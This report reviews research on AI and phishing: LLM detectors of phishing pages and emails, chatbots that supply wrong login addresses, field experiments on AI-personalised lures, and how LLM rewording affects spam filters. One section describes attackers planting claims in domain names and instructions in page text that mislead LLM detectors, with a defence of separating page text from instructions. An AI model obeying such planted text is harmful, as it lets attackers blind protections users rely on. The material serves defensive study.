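GPT-4.1 found more than three times as much phishing as PhishIntention, but PhishIntention's alerts would be more reliable. GPT-4.1 gave no verdict on 54 of the genuine sites. The genuine sites all belonged to known brands, and there were only 243 of them, so a few more or fewer errors would change the last column a great deal. Still, none of these precisions would be acceptable for blocking pages automatically. PhishLLM's much lower false-positive rate was measured on different sites, so it can't be compared exactly with GPT-4.1's, but it suggests that an old model with several checks around it can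 be more useful than a newer one by itself.

Gaps in the brand list may not be the main problem. When Ji and Kim added the missing brands to Phishpedia's list, its detection rate rose only from 35.2% to 43.2%. The remaining misses must have other causes, such as pages with no clear logo. An LLM can use the text on such pages. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, 84.4% of the AI-built pages named the brand, while only 18.2% showed its logo.

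Models that run on a company's own computers did less well. The best of Ji and Kim's open-weight models detected 70.1% of the phishing pages. *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection* (2025) describes a test of 15 small models with no special training for the task. Nine were practical to use, and most of these classified at least 80% of 1,000 websites correctly. They did worse than the best commercial models, but a company can use them without sending its employees' browsing data to an outside provider.

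### When the attacker writes the evidence

An LLM that judges a domain name reads text that the attacker chose. In their *ClaimMirage* experiments, Chiba and colleagues measured how much this matters, using made-up names that imitated 64 brands. They added short claims about the name itself to some names and unrelated words of the same length to others, to control for the effect of length. Five open-weight models made 622,080 judgments in September 2026.

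When told which brand a domain name might be imitating and what that brand's official domain was, Llama 3.3 70B raised an alert for 90.2% of the names with unrelated words but only 44.8% of those with one kind of claim. When the same model had no information about the brand, another kind of claim increased its alert rate from 32.3% to 98.0%.

The effect depended heavily on the model and the instructions. With the official domain supplied, the drop was at most 1.4 points for Gemma 3 27B but reached 68.6 points for the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. The small model was a poor detector anyway, because it also flagged at least three quarters of the brands' genuine domains with that input format. When Llama was given only the brand's name, rewording the task changed the drop from 23.3 to 64.5 points. Developers therefore have to test the exact model and instructions their product uses rather than rely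 on someone else's test. Chiba and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models or any live phishing site.

The attacker also writes the page's text and can use it to mislead the model. When Liu and colleagues planted misleading instructions in pages that PhishLLM examined, the share of login pages it recognised as such fell from 92% to 3%. After they marked the page's text off from the model's own instructions, the share was 91%. They also advise developers to keep those instructions secret, so the defence might be weaker against an attacker who has seen them.

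In the 45.3-point case, the application already had both the official domain and the name under examination. A line of ordinary code can establish that they differ without being influenced by any claim in the name. The LLM would then only have to judge which brand the name or page refers to, the task that Mashood and Nabeel found LLMs do well.

### Chatbots that give out the wrong address

LLMs also create a risk when users ask them where to log in. Netcraft, which sells phishing detection, asked GPT-4.1 models for the login addresses of 50 brands (*Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*). The models gave 131 different hostnames on 97 domains. The brands controlled 64 of those domains, 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses.

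Netcraft found that 33 of the 97 domains (34%) did not belong to the brand, though it reports the 34% as a share of the 131 hostnames. The figure doesn't support Netcraft's suggestion that one user in three would get a wrong address, because the company counted each address once. A wrong address that a model gave once therefore counts as much as a right one that it gave fifty times.

The unregistered names are still a problem. An attacker who registered one could receive visitors without sending a lure, and those visitors would trust the address because a chatbot had supplied it. This is perhaps the most novel thing AI adds to the supply of lookalike domains, though Netcraft reports no case of an attacker doing it. Netcraft did find a related live case, in which the AI search engine Perplexity gave a fake Wells Fargo page on a free hosting service as its top answer.

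Smaller companies fared worse in Netcraft's test, probably because they appear less often in training data. Mashood and Nabeel found a similar pattern when they asked models to list 50 domains for each brand. For brands with few domains, the models tended to fill the list with plausible names that didn't exist.

### What ownership records and lists can fix

A chatbot or detector can check an address against an allowlist of domains known to be genuine. This would catch most invented login addresses, and no claim inside a domain name can affect the check. But building and maintaining an allowlist is work that LLMs were supposed to save. LLMs can do part of it, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed domains from memory with an average precision of 82%, and WHOIS records can help remove the wrong ones. Someone still has to keep the list current, or the detector will flag each new product site that ExampleCorp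 launches.

WHOIS records cover domains that aren't on any list, but owners can hide their names. Mashood and Nabeel could identify the domains of some brands, including Cloudflare and Discord, only by the registrar they used. Even with WHOIS records, the models rejected at least a fifth of the domains that brands owned.

Knowing whether the real company owns a lookalike domain is also not enough to tell whether the domain is used for phishing. In Wung and colleagues' count, about ten times as many lookalikes hosted unrelated legitimate businesses as belonged to the real company or led to its site. An ownership check would clear the company's own domains but leave the unrelated businesses under suspicion. To distinguish those businesses from phishing sites, a detector has to look at the page or, as PhishLumos does, at the server and certificates behind it.

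Ownership records are least useful when the attacker doesn't own the domain. On a free hosting service the record names the platform, and on a hacked site it names the business the attacker broke into. PhishLLM has a similar gap, because it treats a hacked site as legitimate if Google has already indexed the domain.

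## Do people click more often on phishing written by AI?

When a phishing link leads to a hacked site or a free hosting page, the recipient can learn little from the domain, so the attack depends mostly on the lure. Since 2023, several teams have tested whether people click more often when an AI model wrote the lure. In these experiments, personalisation greatly raised click rates, but AI authorship by itself made little difference. Lures by skilled human writers usually drew as many clicks as the models' lures, or more.

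### An experiment on 7,700 university staff

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at TU Braunschweig, a German university. The researchers sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 employees as part of the university's regular security training. Anyone who clicked the link saw a page explaining the exercise.

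The team searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information about 4,010 of them. The other 3,731 could only receive generic phishing. Each employee got one of four kinds of email:

- AI spear phishing went to 3,310 people. LLMs summarised up to five web pages about each person and wrote an email to suit, such as a conference invitation or a proposal to collaborate.
- Human spear phishing went to 100 people. A senior researcher who specialises in phishing spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing, and used the same set of invented senders.
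- AI generic phishing was a single survey invitation, which the team chose from three drafts by OpenAI's GPT-4o.
- Human generic phishing was a single password-reset message, based on one from the university's earlier training.

The table gives clicks as a share of delivered emails.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI spear phishing | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Human spear phishing | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
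| AI generic phishing | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Human generic phishing | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper gives 10.0% for AI spear phishing because it divides by the 3,310 emails sent, but by emails delivered for the other three.

The click rates for the two generic emails differed by 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance, so AI authorship alone did not raise clicks here. But this compares only one AI email with one human email, and they had different subjects. Staff had also seen password-reset lures in earlier training, which may have made the human email easier to recognise.

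Personalisation made a much larger difference. Czybik and colleagues say that it nearly tripled the click rate. That overstates the effect, because most of the generic emails went to people with no public information, many of whom may rarely read their university email. A fairer comparison uses the 600 people with public information who also got a generic email. They received 547 of these emails and clicked on 32, or 5.9%. By this comparison, personalisation by AI raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8. In this smaller group, the AI generic email did slightly better than the human one (18 clicks from 264 emails, compared with 14 from 283), which is another sign that neither was really stronger.

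People clicked on the human expert's emails far more often than on the AI's. Only 99 of the expert's emails were delivered, so their true click rate could be between about 17% and 34%, but even 17% is well above the AI's 10.4%. The expert's emails also drew about four times as many clicks as generic ones sent to similar people. One specialist wrote them all, so another writer might have done better or worse.

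### Why more information did not help the AI

The team expected the models to do best against people with a lot of public information. They sorted the recipients of AI spear phishing into three groups by the length of the profile the model had written about each person. The click rate was 12.7% for the shortest profiles, 12.1% for the middle group and 6.3% for the longest.

People clicked on generic phishing at similar rates whatever the length of their profile. Across the two generic emails, 10 of 183 people with short profiles clicked, 12 of 181 in the middle group and 10 of 183 with long profiles. The numbers are small, but they don't support one possible explanation, that people with a large public presence get more unsolicited email and are more careful. If that were so, they should also have clicked less on generic phishing.

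Czybik and colleagues think instead that the models handled long profiles badly. A model given a few facts repeated them, which kept the email closely tied to the recipient, but a model given many paraphrased them and drifted towards general topics. Their measurements give this only modest support. The median share of a profile's words that reappeared in the email was 17% for the longest profiles and 18% for the others, a difference that seems too small to have halved the click rate. The cause of this well-established drop is therefore still uncertain.

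A stronger model might not have had this problem. The team used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters that ran on their own hardware, partly for privacy and partly because they assumed that an attacker would avoid commercial services, which could detect the abuse. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles, but the team did not measure whether those profiles led to more clicks. They treat the human expert's 24.2% as an upper limit for better models, but there is no strong reason to do so, since one person's seven-minute effort is unlikely to be the best possible lure.

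The university also insisted on warning staff, so a week before the first phishing email everyone received training material and advice to delete suspicious messages. The team cites an earlier experiment in which people clicked more often without such a warning, so click rates would probably have been higher if staff had not been warned. The warning may have reduced clicks on generic emails more than on personalised ones, because training usually teaches people to recognise familiar templates. If so, the experiment overstates the benefit of personalisation.

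### When AI matched the experts

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), found no gap in click rates between AI and human experts. They recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities and offered each a $5 gift card or a donation. The participants gave their affiliation and field of work and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers did not tell them that the emails would imitate phishing.

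The team divided them at random into four groups:

- The control group received a toned-down version of a real scam email about a paid research workshop. 12% clicked.
- A second group received an email by human experts that offered a place on a research project. 54% clicked.
- Members of a third group each received an individual email by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, based on a profile that an AI tool had compiled. 54% clicked.
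- The fourth group received the same kind of AI email, but two of the researchers could correct it first. 56% clicked.

These percentages correspond to 3 clicks from 26 people, 13 from 24, 14 from 26 and 14 from 25. Equal results in groups this small do not show that the AI and expert emails are equally effective. The true click rate for either could be from about 35% to 71%, and the true difference between them could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction.

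A mistake also affected the expert group. In 11 of the 24 emails, the link covered the last 25 words instead of a short phrase. Eight of the 11 recipients clicked (72%), compared with five of the 13 who got the email as intended (38%). The larger link may have attracted attention, the mistake may have made the email seem more human, or the difference may be chance. If the mistake did raise clicks, a correct expert email would have had a much lower click rate than the AI.

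The expert email was also less personal than the AI emails. The experts wrote one message for the whole group, on a topic broad enough to interest almost any student or researcher, and changed only the name. The AI tool could mention each recipient's own projects. In participants' later comments, about 40% of the AI groups said personalisation had made them trust the message, compared with about 20% of the expert group and none of the control group. The experiment therefore shows that an individual email by AI can do about as well as a good shared email by experts, but not how experts would have done if they had written to each person separately, as the researcher in Braunschweig did.

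The two experiments probably disagree mostly because they used different models and different amounts of human effort. Heiding and colleagues used one of the best models of its time and had experts write one email, while Czybik and colleagues used small models and had an expert write 100 emails.

Human corrections to the AI emails made no visible difference, with 14 clicks in each AI group. The researchers edited the text of 48% of the emails in the fourth group, but three quarters of the edits changed only one or a few words. The AI's research was correct and sufficient for 88% of the people and described the wrong person for 4%.

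### Where "54% against 12%" comes from

The most widely repeated figure about AI phishing comes from this experiment. Microsoft (2025) wrote in its annual *Digital Defense Report* that AI-automated phishing emails achieved a 54% click rate "compared to 12% for standard attempts", and called this a 4.5-fold increase. The nearest footnote, on a later sentence about profits, cites a 2024 preprint of the study by Heiding and colleagues.

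Both numbers are accurate, but one is for personalised AI emails and the other is for a generic scam. Microsoft left out the human experts in the same experiment, whose emails also had a 54% click rate. Without that result, a reader could easily conclude that AI-written phishing is four and a half times as effective as phishing written by people.

Later accounts dropped more of the figure's context. Microsoft's *AI's double-edged influence* (2025), an infographic based on the report, repeats the two percentages without naming the study. Its endnote credits all data without another stated source to Microsoft's incident response team, so the figures appear to describe real attacks. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* adds "than human ones" in its headline, which is a different claim from Microsoft's.

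The 4.5-fold figure compares personalised with generic phishing, and it is imprecise because only three people in the control group clicked. A ratio from about 1.5 to 14 would fit the data. The 1.8-fold figure from Braunschweig is a better guide to how much AI personalisation helped an attacker at that time, because it rests on hundreds of clicks by employees at work, although it reflects weaker models.

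### Other experiments

Two tests from 2023 compared earlier models with human writers. IBM's X-Force security team sent employees one phishing email written by AI and one written by its own specialists. In *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models* (2024), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues sent students emails offering a coffee-shop gift card. GPT-4 wrote some of the emails, people following a set of rules for persuasive phishing wrote others, and GPT-4 and people wrote some together.

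Czybik and colleagues also summarise two larger field studies of AI-written phishing, one by Bethany and colleagues at a university and one by Weinz and colleagues (2025) in three organisations. Researchers at Brigham Young University in Utah ran a pilot in which people judged personalised text messages written by GPT-4 and by humans. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later survey from the same university on how much personal detail matters.

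| Experiment | Design | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2023 | One AI email and one human email | Company employees | 14% clicked on the human email, 11% on the AI email |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | Gift-card emails, sent again after three days to people who had not clicked | 112 people at universities | Control 19–28%, GPT-4 30–44%, human rules 69–79%, GPT-4 with human rules 43–81% |
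| Bethany and colleagues | Phishing that seemed to come from inside the university, by AI and by humans | 9,129 people | AI matched the human emails |
| Weinz and colleagues, 2025 | Ordinary phishing, phishing with QR codes and AI-written phishing | 36,699 people | AI emails passed 30% at a smaller company, as a share of emails opened, and sometimes beat ordinary phishing |
| Brigham Young pilot | Participants judged personalised text messages by AI and humans | 25 people | The AI messages' lead was not statistically significant |
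| Francia and colleagues, 2026 | Participants knew the emails were simulated phishing and stated what they would do | 180 US workers, 1,436 ratings | The odds of a stated click rose 28% with each added level of personal detail |

The click rates in this table range from 11% to 81%, mostly because the experiments had different settings. Only comparisons within a single experiment are much use for judging AI's effect.

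Every result in the 2024 gift-card experiment is a range because only 77 of the 112 participants replied to the follow-up messages. The lower figure is the share of everyone in the group who clicked. The upper figure leaves out people who neither clicked nor replied, since they may never have read the email. The click rate for GPT-4's emails is 30% by the first measure and 44% by the second, with the same number of clicks.

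Human-designed emails got clearly more clicks than the GPT-4 email in that experiment, but they also had features it lacked, including a logo and the name of the recipient's university. The participants had signed up for a gift card, so an email that offered one was unusually plausible. These conditions help explain click rates of up to 79%, which a real campaign is unlikely to achieve.

The two experiments by Heiding's teams don't by themselves show that AI caught up with humans between 2023 and 2024, because more than the models changed. The models did improve, and by the researchers' own judgment 71% of the AI emails in the later experiment needed no changes, compared with 25% a year earlier. However, the shares for the earlier year are all multiples of 25%, which suggests that they rest on very few emails. GPT-4 had written one email for everyone, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to each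 person individually, so better writing and more personalisation both contributed to the AI's gain. Meanwhile, the experts' click rate fell from at least 69% to 54%, with a different email and different participants.

Today's models could probably close much of the gap between the small models tested in Braunschweig and a human expert, but none of these experiments used a model released in 2026. Even the 2026 paper by Francia and colleagues used GPT-4o.

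### Which personal details make a lure convincing

Francia and colleagues tried to find out how much detail a lure needs. Participants gave their name, job title, responsibilities, the first name of a colleague and a description of a shared project. GPT-4o then wrote eight emails for each participant, two at each of four levels of detail. The lowest level used only the name of the workplace, the next added the person's name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the highest added the colleague and the project.

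The average rating for how convincing the emails were rose by 2.4 points out of 100 with each level of detail, or about 7 points from the lowest to the highest. The odds that a participant would choose to open the link rose by 28% per level. Over three steps, that made the odds about 2.1 times as high for the most detailed emails as for the least detailed. Emails from a named person who mentioned the colleague also scored higher than emails from a department. However, the model chose the sender in each email, so other differences between the emails may explain part of that gap.

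This seems to contradict the result from Braunschweig, where the longest profiles led to the fewest clicks. The participants' comments suggest that more information helps an attacker only if it is accurate and the model uses it well. Details made an email more convincing when they matched the person's real job and routine, and more suspicious when they were wrong, vague or out of place in an email. Francia and colleagues got their details from the participants, so most were correct. The models in Braunschweig collected theirs from web pages and sometimes confused people with similar names.

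People also disagree about what makes a message suspicious. In the 2024 gift-card experiment, some participants clicked because they wanted the gift card, while others held back because they thought a company would never give one away. It is therefore hard to write one message that works on everyone, which is a reason to expect messages tailored to each person to do better. People can tailor messages too. Francia and colleagues cite an earlier study in which human phishing writers who knew more about their targets fooled more of them.

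The survey cannot show how many people would click in real life. Participants knew that every email was simulated phishing, and they chose from a list of responses instead of dealing with a full inbox. The survey also included no human-written emails, so it measures the effect of detail, not of AI.

### Can people tell that AI wrote a message?

Participants in the Brigham Young pilot correctly identified whether a human or AI had written a text about 52% of the time, close to chance. This suggests that readers can't look for signs of AI writing in the way they were once told to look for bad spelling and clumsy grammar as signs of phishing. The pilot's 25 participants were enough to rule out a reliable ability to tell the difference, but not a modest one.

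Even if people could reliably recognise AI-written emails, this would be of limited use against phishing. Many people now use AI to write ordinary work emails, and recognising AI writing would not help anyone spot a lure written by a human expert.

Participants in Heiding and colleagues' 2026 experiment rated the presentation of the AI emails as highly as that of the expert email. Their most common reason for suspicion was the sender, because the researchers had to send the emails from their own domains. AI can improve the text of a lure, but it cannot give the attacker a genuine address at the organisation they are imitating. The attacker still needs a lookalike domain or a hacked account, or has to hope that the recipient doesn't check the sender.

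### Why AI overtook humans in Hoxhunt's tests

Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, sends simulated phishing to its customers' employees. Since 2023 it has compared lures written by AI with lures written by its own specialists, and its results are the main evidence that AI now writes better phishing than humans do.

| | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate on human lures | 4.2% | 2.25% | −46% |
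| Click rate on AI lures | 2.9% | 2.78% | −4% |
| AI lures compared with human lures | 31% fewer clicks | 24% more clicks | |

Between 2023 and 2025, the click rate for AI-written lures went from well below that of human-written lures to well above it. This happened because the rate for human-written lures fell by almost half, while the rate for AI-written lures fell only slightly. If the human-written lures had kept their 2023 click rate, AI would still have been about a third behind in 2025.

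This has at least two possible explanations. Employees may have become better at spotting all kinds of phishing, in which case AI lures must have improved a good deal to keep their click rate, and Hoxhunt is right to see progress. Or employees may have learned to recognise the style of Hoxhunt's specialists in particular while AI lures were still unfamiliar, which could happen even if AI had not improved at all.

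Results from Braunschweig fit either explanation. Two training campaigns there in 2024 used password-reset lures and got click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, while a similar message in the later experiment got 4.1%. Czybik and colleagues suggest that staff had become more alert to generic templates, although holidays and unused accounts could also explain the drop. Hoxhunt could separate the two explanations by sending the same human-written lures from 2023 to new, untrained employees. Until then, the results show only that AI lures held up better than human ones among people who receive regular training. Hoxhunt also has a commercial interest in showing that AI phishing is a growing threat.

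### What a click does and doesn't show

A click shows that the lure got someone's attention and did not raise enough suspicion to stop them, but the attacker usually needs more, such as a password or a payment. None of the main experiments measured whether people would go on to provide these, because their links led to a training page or a survey. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimates of how often a click earns the attacker money. The closest available evidence is Oest and colleagues' figure for later fraud among one company's customers.

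People who click on some lures may also be less likely to enter a password. Someone who clicks on a password-reset message expects to type one, while someone who clicks on a conference invitation may only be curious and may leave when the page asks for a login. In the survey after the Braunschweig experiment, people who had clicked on AI spear phishing named curiosity as their strongest motive, though only 14 people answered that question. If curious visitors type their passwords less often, the gap between 10.4% and 4.1% overstates the advantage of the personalised emails.

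A higher click rate also matters less to some attackers than to others. Suppose one stolen login is enough to get into a company's network, and each recipient decides independently. At the like-for-like click rates from Braunschweig, an attacker who emails ten people has a 45% chance of at least one click with generic emails and a 67% chance with AI spear phishing. With a hundred recipients, the chance is above 99% for either type of email. Personalisation helps most when an attacker needs a particular person to click or earns money from each victim separately.

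Click rates don't measure what people do with a phishing email when they don't click. Reporting it can help the company remove it from other inboxes, but deleting it warns nobody. Among participants in Francia and colleagues' survey who would not have clicked, reporting became less common and deletion more common as the emails became more personal. If people do the same at work, spear phishing could be harder to stop than its click rate suggests.

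The university in Braunschweig exempted the simulated emails from its spam filter, so the 10.4% applies only to lures that reach the inbox.

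## Do filters and language models catch AI-written phishing?

Real lures, unlike the simulated emails in Braunschweig, first have to get past a mail filter, which checks much more than the text.

### What a mail filter examines

Suppose an attacker sends ExampleCorp's customers a message from an address at `example-login.test`. The customers' mail provider can check four things:

1. The sender. A domain's owner can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail (Sender Policy Framework, or SPF) and can sign each message with a key that receivers look up (DomainKeys Identified Mail, or DKIM). A third record, DMARC, lets the owner ask receivers to reject mail that shows the domain as its sender but passes neither check. These checks can stop the attacker from sending as `example.com`, but not as `example-login.test`, which the attacker owns and can set up correctly. Filters also keep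 a record of how each domain and server has behaved, and a new domain has no good record to draw on.
2. The links. The filter can look them up on blocklists or open the page behind them.
3. The wording. Software compares the text with known phishing and with ordinary mail.
4. Patterns across many messages, such as the same sender, link or text arriving in hundreds of inboxes within an hour.

A language model directly changes only the wording of a phishing email. It can remove the spelling mistakes that used to give lures away, and *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that LLM-written phishing is closer in meaning to legitimate mail than older phishing is. It can also word every copy of a message differently, which hides one of the patterns across a campaign. But it can't give a new domain a good reputation, and the link still has to lead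 to the attacker's page.

Many phishing emails contain little text for a filter to judge. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.9 million different phishing emails that people reported to APWG between June 2025 and June 2026. About 5% carried a PDF, and these emails had much shorter messages because the lure was in the PDF. Nearly two thirds of the PDFs were fake private-company invoices with a request to make contact offline, for example by phone.

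In the same study, 73.0% of all emails asked the reader to visit a web address, which a filter can check. Among invoice emails, however, 46.9% in 2025 asked for offline contact, up from 6.7% in a collection of emails from 2015. A filter can't follow a phone number as it can a link. The shift to offline contact began before language models were common, and an attacker doesn't need one to ask for a phone call.

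### Ten detectors on human and AI text

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of research on LLM-written phishing, tested ten text detectors on messages written by people and by LLMs. Five detectors came from academic papers. The other five, which the team calls industrial, are publicly available tools, including SpamAssassin and Rspamd, which many mail servers run. None is a large provider's filter, such as Gmail's. The team used each detector as released, without further training.

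They scored the detectors with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes both kinds of error into account:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of phishing messages that the detector flags and misses. FP and TN are the numbers of legitimate messages that it flags and passes. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. If half the messages are phishing, a detector that flags 90% of them and 10% of the legitimate ones scores 0.8.

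| Detector | Type | MCC on human-written text | MCC on LLM-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | Academic | 0.779 | 0.528 |
| ScamLLM | Academic | 0.632 | 0.417 |
| SpamAssassin | Industrial | 0.451 | 0.310 |
| Phishing Email Agent | Industrial | 0.217 | 0.275 |
| Rspamd | Industrial | 0.214 | 0.193 |
| SpamScanner | Industrial | 0.141 | 0.097 |
| PiMRef | Academic | 0.083 | 0.076 |
| T5-Phishing | Academic | 0.082 | −0.044 |

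The other two detectors, XGBoost and PhishingV3, also did worse on LLM-written text, so only Phishing Email Agent did better.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AI authorship may not be the cause of the lower scores. The human and LLM messages came from different public collections, which may also differ in subject, age and labelling. The share of phishing in each collection affects the scores too. The detector in the example above would score 0.62 instead of 0.8 if only one message in ten were phishing, even though the detector itself would be no worse.

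For most of these detectors, the low scores on human-written phishing are a bigger problem than the drop. Five of the eight in the table scored below 0.25 on human-written phishing, although some had done very well in their developers' own tests. T5-Phishing comes from a university study by Bethany and colleagues. *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024) reports that their detection method reached an F1 score of 98.96 out of 100 on LLM-written emails that the university's filters had missed.

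Opara, Modesti and Golightly trained the XGBoost detector on features of writing style, such as the number of commands and the density of clauses. They report 96% accuracy in *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (2025). When Chen and colleagues tested it on phishing emails generated by six LLMs, its MCC ranged from 0.15 to 0.23. Both detectors had probably learned features of their training emails that other collections lack.

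Detection varied widely with the LLM that wrote the messages, even when the instructions were the same. SecureNet's MCC was 0.64 on messages by Llama and Ministral, 0.35 on those by GPT-5.4 and about 0.2 on those by DeepSeek and Claude. It detected only 7.4% of DeepSeek's phishing, while XGBoost detected 87.8%. But the two had almost the same MCC on DeepSeek's messages, so XGBoost must have wrongly flagged many legitimate ones, about 72% if half the messages were phishing.

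Chen and colleagues also investigated why wording is a weaker sign of phishing in LLM-written text. They rated every message on six principles of persuasion, such as authority, liking and scarcity, and combined these into 21 pairs. In human writing, phishing scored higher than legitimate mail on every pair. In LLM writing, phishing scored higher on only two pairs and legitimate mail on twelve. LLMs had made phishing more persuasive, but they had made ordinary messages even more persuasive, so a persuasive tone was no longer much of a warning sign.

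The request in a message may be a better sign, and Chen and colleagues suggest that detectors should concentrate on it. LLMs can identify the request reliably. When Park and colleagues were choosing a model for their study, GPT-5.1 identified the requested action with an F1 score of 0.990 on 1,000 emails that two researchers had labelled by hand. But all of these emails were phishing, and genuine messages from banks and parcel services also ask people to follow links, so a detector still has to work out whether the sender is entitled to make the request.

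### The same message in different words

Some tests have an LLM reword existing messages, which avoids comparing different collections. *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (Thapa, Chahal and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier results for GPT-4 and two simple statistical classifiers, Naive Bayes and logistic regression. The last column shows the stronger of two kinds of rewording.

| Detector | Accuracy on original emails | Accuracy on reworded emails |
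|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.5% | 94.3% |
| Naive Bayes | 97.2% | 90.7% |
| Logistic regression | 96.8% | 88.6% |

GPT-4 started with the lowest error rate and lost the fewest points, and Thapa and colleagues describe it as more resilient. But its error rate rose by a factor of 3.8, from 1.5% to 5.7%, while those of the two simple classifiers rose by factors of 3.3 and 3.6. Relative to its starting error rate, GPT-4 was therefore no more resilient than they were.

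No single way of rewording defeats every filter. Chen and colleagues tested filters on three reworded versions of the same 1,600 phishing messages, and the results differed significantly between versions. From one version to another, ScamLLM's MCC fell from 0.57 to 0.01 and SecureNet's from 0.74 to 0.46, while SpamAssassin's rose from 0.23 to 0.42. An attacker who doesn't know which filter the recipient uses can't be sure that rewording a message will help. A provider that combines several different detectors would benefit from these differences between filters.

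LLM rewriting may not make emails any harder for a strong recent model to classify. For *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025), Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray had an LLM write six variants of each of 3,300 real emails, which gave them 23,100 phishing, spam and legitimate emails. They have since tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, and Qwen-2.5-72B, an older model with downloadable weights. Qwen was less accurate on the variants than on the originals. Gemini was equally accurate on both or up to two percentage points better on the variants.

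The two models also made different kinds of mistake. Given only the subject and body of each email, Qwen classed 1,190 phishing emails as legitimate, compared with 33 for Gemini. But Gemini classed 398 legitimate emails as phishing, compared with 29 for Qwen. If about a third of the emails were legitimate, Gemini's false-positive rate was about 5%, which is too high for a filter that deletes mail.

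Toth and colleagues then added the sender's address, the links and the names of attachments. Gemini's missed phishing emails fell from 33 to 13 and its false alarms from 398 to 215. The extra information would probably help less in practice, because an LLM had invented much of it under rules that gave phishing variants deceptive domains and let legitimate ones have genuine company domains, a clearer division than in real mail.

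The test also revealed labelling mistakes. One email that an old public collection lists as phishing was a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. When a detector gets only a few dozen emails wrong out of thousands, mislabelled emails can account for a noticeable share of its measured errors.

There is less evidence about the large mail providers. Toth and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which LLM rewording substantially reduced the accuracy of Gmail's spam filter, SpamAssassin and the commercial product Proofpoint. In the 2025 study by Opara and colleagues, phishing emails written by GPT-4o got past the filters of major providers. Teesside University, where the work took place, concludes in a summary that current filters sacrifice security to avoid wrongly flagging legitimate mail.

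That preference is reasonable when phishing is rare, because even a small rise in the false-positive rate can make real alerts hard to find among the false ones. Tests of this kind also tend to understate what a provider can detect, because a few messages sent from a researcher's new account don't create the patterns a provider would notice if a criminal sent the same messages to a hundred thousand customers.

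### One flagged email in 3,949

Czybik and colleagues report that, in the Braunschweig experiment, the university's commercial spam filter and threat management system flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails (0.03%).

This seems to conflict with the university's decision to put the sending server on the filter's whitelist, a list of senders whose mail it always accepts. The filter therefore couldn't have stopped anything during the experiment, so the count must come from a separate check or from verdicts that the filter recorded without acting on them. If the whitelist still applied during that check, the emails may have passed because of the whitelist rather than their wording.

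Even without the whitelist, the filter would have had less evidence than a real attack provides. The links led to a harmless training page, so a link check would have been right to find nothing wrong. The server belonged to a phishing-training platform, not a criminal. The result is best read as a test of wording alone, on one filter, and it suggests that a filter can hardly detect a phishing email posing as a plausible conference invitation from its wording. It doesn't show that AI-written emails pass more easily than human ones, because the team says the emails were hard to distinguish from ordinary mail whoever wrote them.

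The campaign reused its senders, a weakness that better writing could not hide. An LLM chose the sender of each email from a set of invented people in five categories, such as conference organisers and training providers, so the same strangers wrote to thousands of employees within two weeks. Czybik and colleagues note that filters could have used the sender names as a reliable signal. A single recipient would not have noticed the repetition, but a system that scans all of the university's mail could have detected it.

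Attackers can easily invent more names, and the researchers expect them to adapt. But each name also needs a domain to send from, and filters learn to block domains that send too much. BIFOLD (2026), the Berlin research institute where some of the team work, said that current defences aren't equipped for automated threats of this kind. The experiment supports that conclusion for filters that judge each message by its text, but it did not include a defence that looks for patterns across the campaign.

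### Language models as detectors

If a filter finds nothing suspicious in an email's wording, an LLM might still notice something odd about the situation, such as a stranger offering a research position from an unfamiliar domain. Heiding and colleagues tested this in their study comparing AI and expert lures. They showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o the sender's address, subject and text of 381 emails and asked how likely each email was to be suspicious. They counted an email as flagged if it scored above 50%.

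| Type of email | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written phishing for real people | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| AI-written phishing for invented people | 250 | 100% | 2% to 50%, depending on the model that wrote it |
| Phishing by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| Ordinary phishing | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Legitimate mail | 18 | 0% | 11% |

Two leading models from the same year differed sharply in how well they detected AI-written phishing. GPT-4o gave AI-written phishing emails average suspicion scores between 24 and 50, compared with 22 for legitimate mail. It barely distinguished some of the phishing from legitimate mail, so a lower threshold would have caught more phishing only by flagging more legitimate mail. Claude's averages were 79 to 84 for AI-written phishing and 15 for legitimate mail.

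Claude's overall detection rate of 97.25% depends heavily on the mix of emails. AI-written messages made up 301 of the 363 phishing emails, and Claude caught all of them. It missed 10 of the 53 ordinary ones, which Heiding and colleagues had expected to be easy to detect. The AI-written emails may have been easier because one team generated them all with similar instructions. Claude often mentioned the sender's address when explaining its suspicions, and an address outside the organisation the sender claims to represent is as easy to spot in an AI-written email as in a human-written one.

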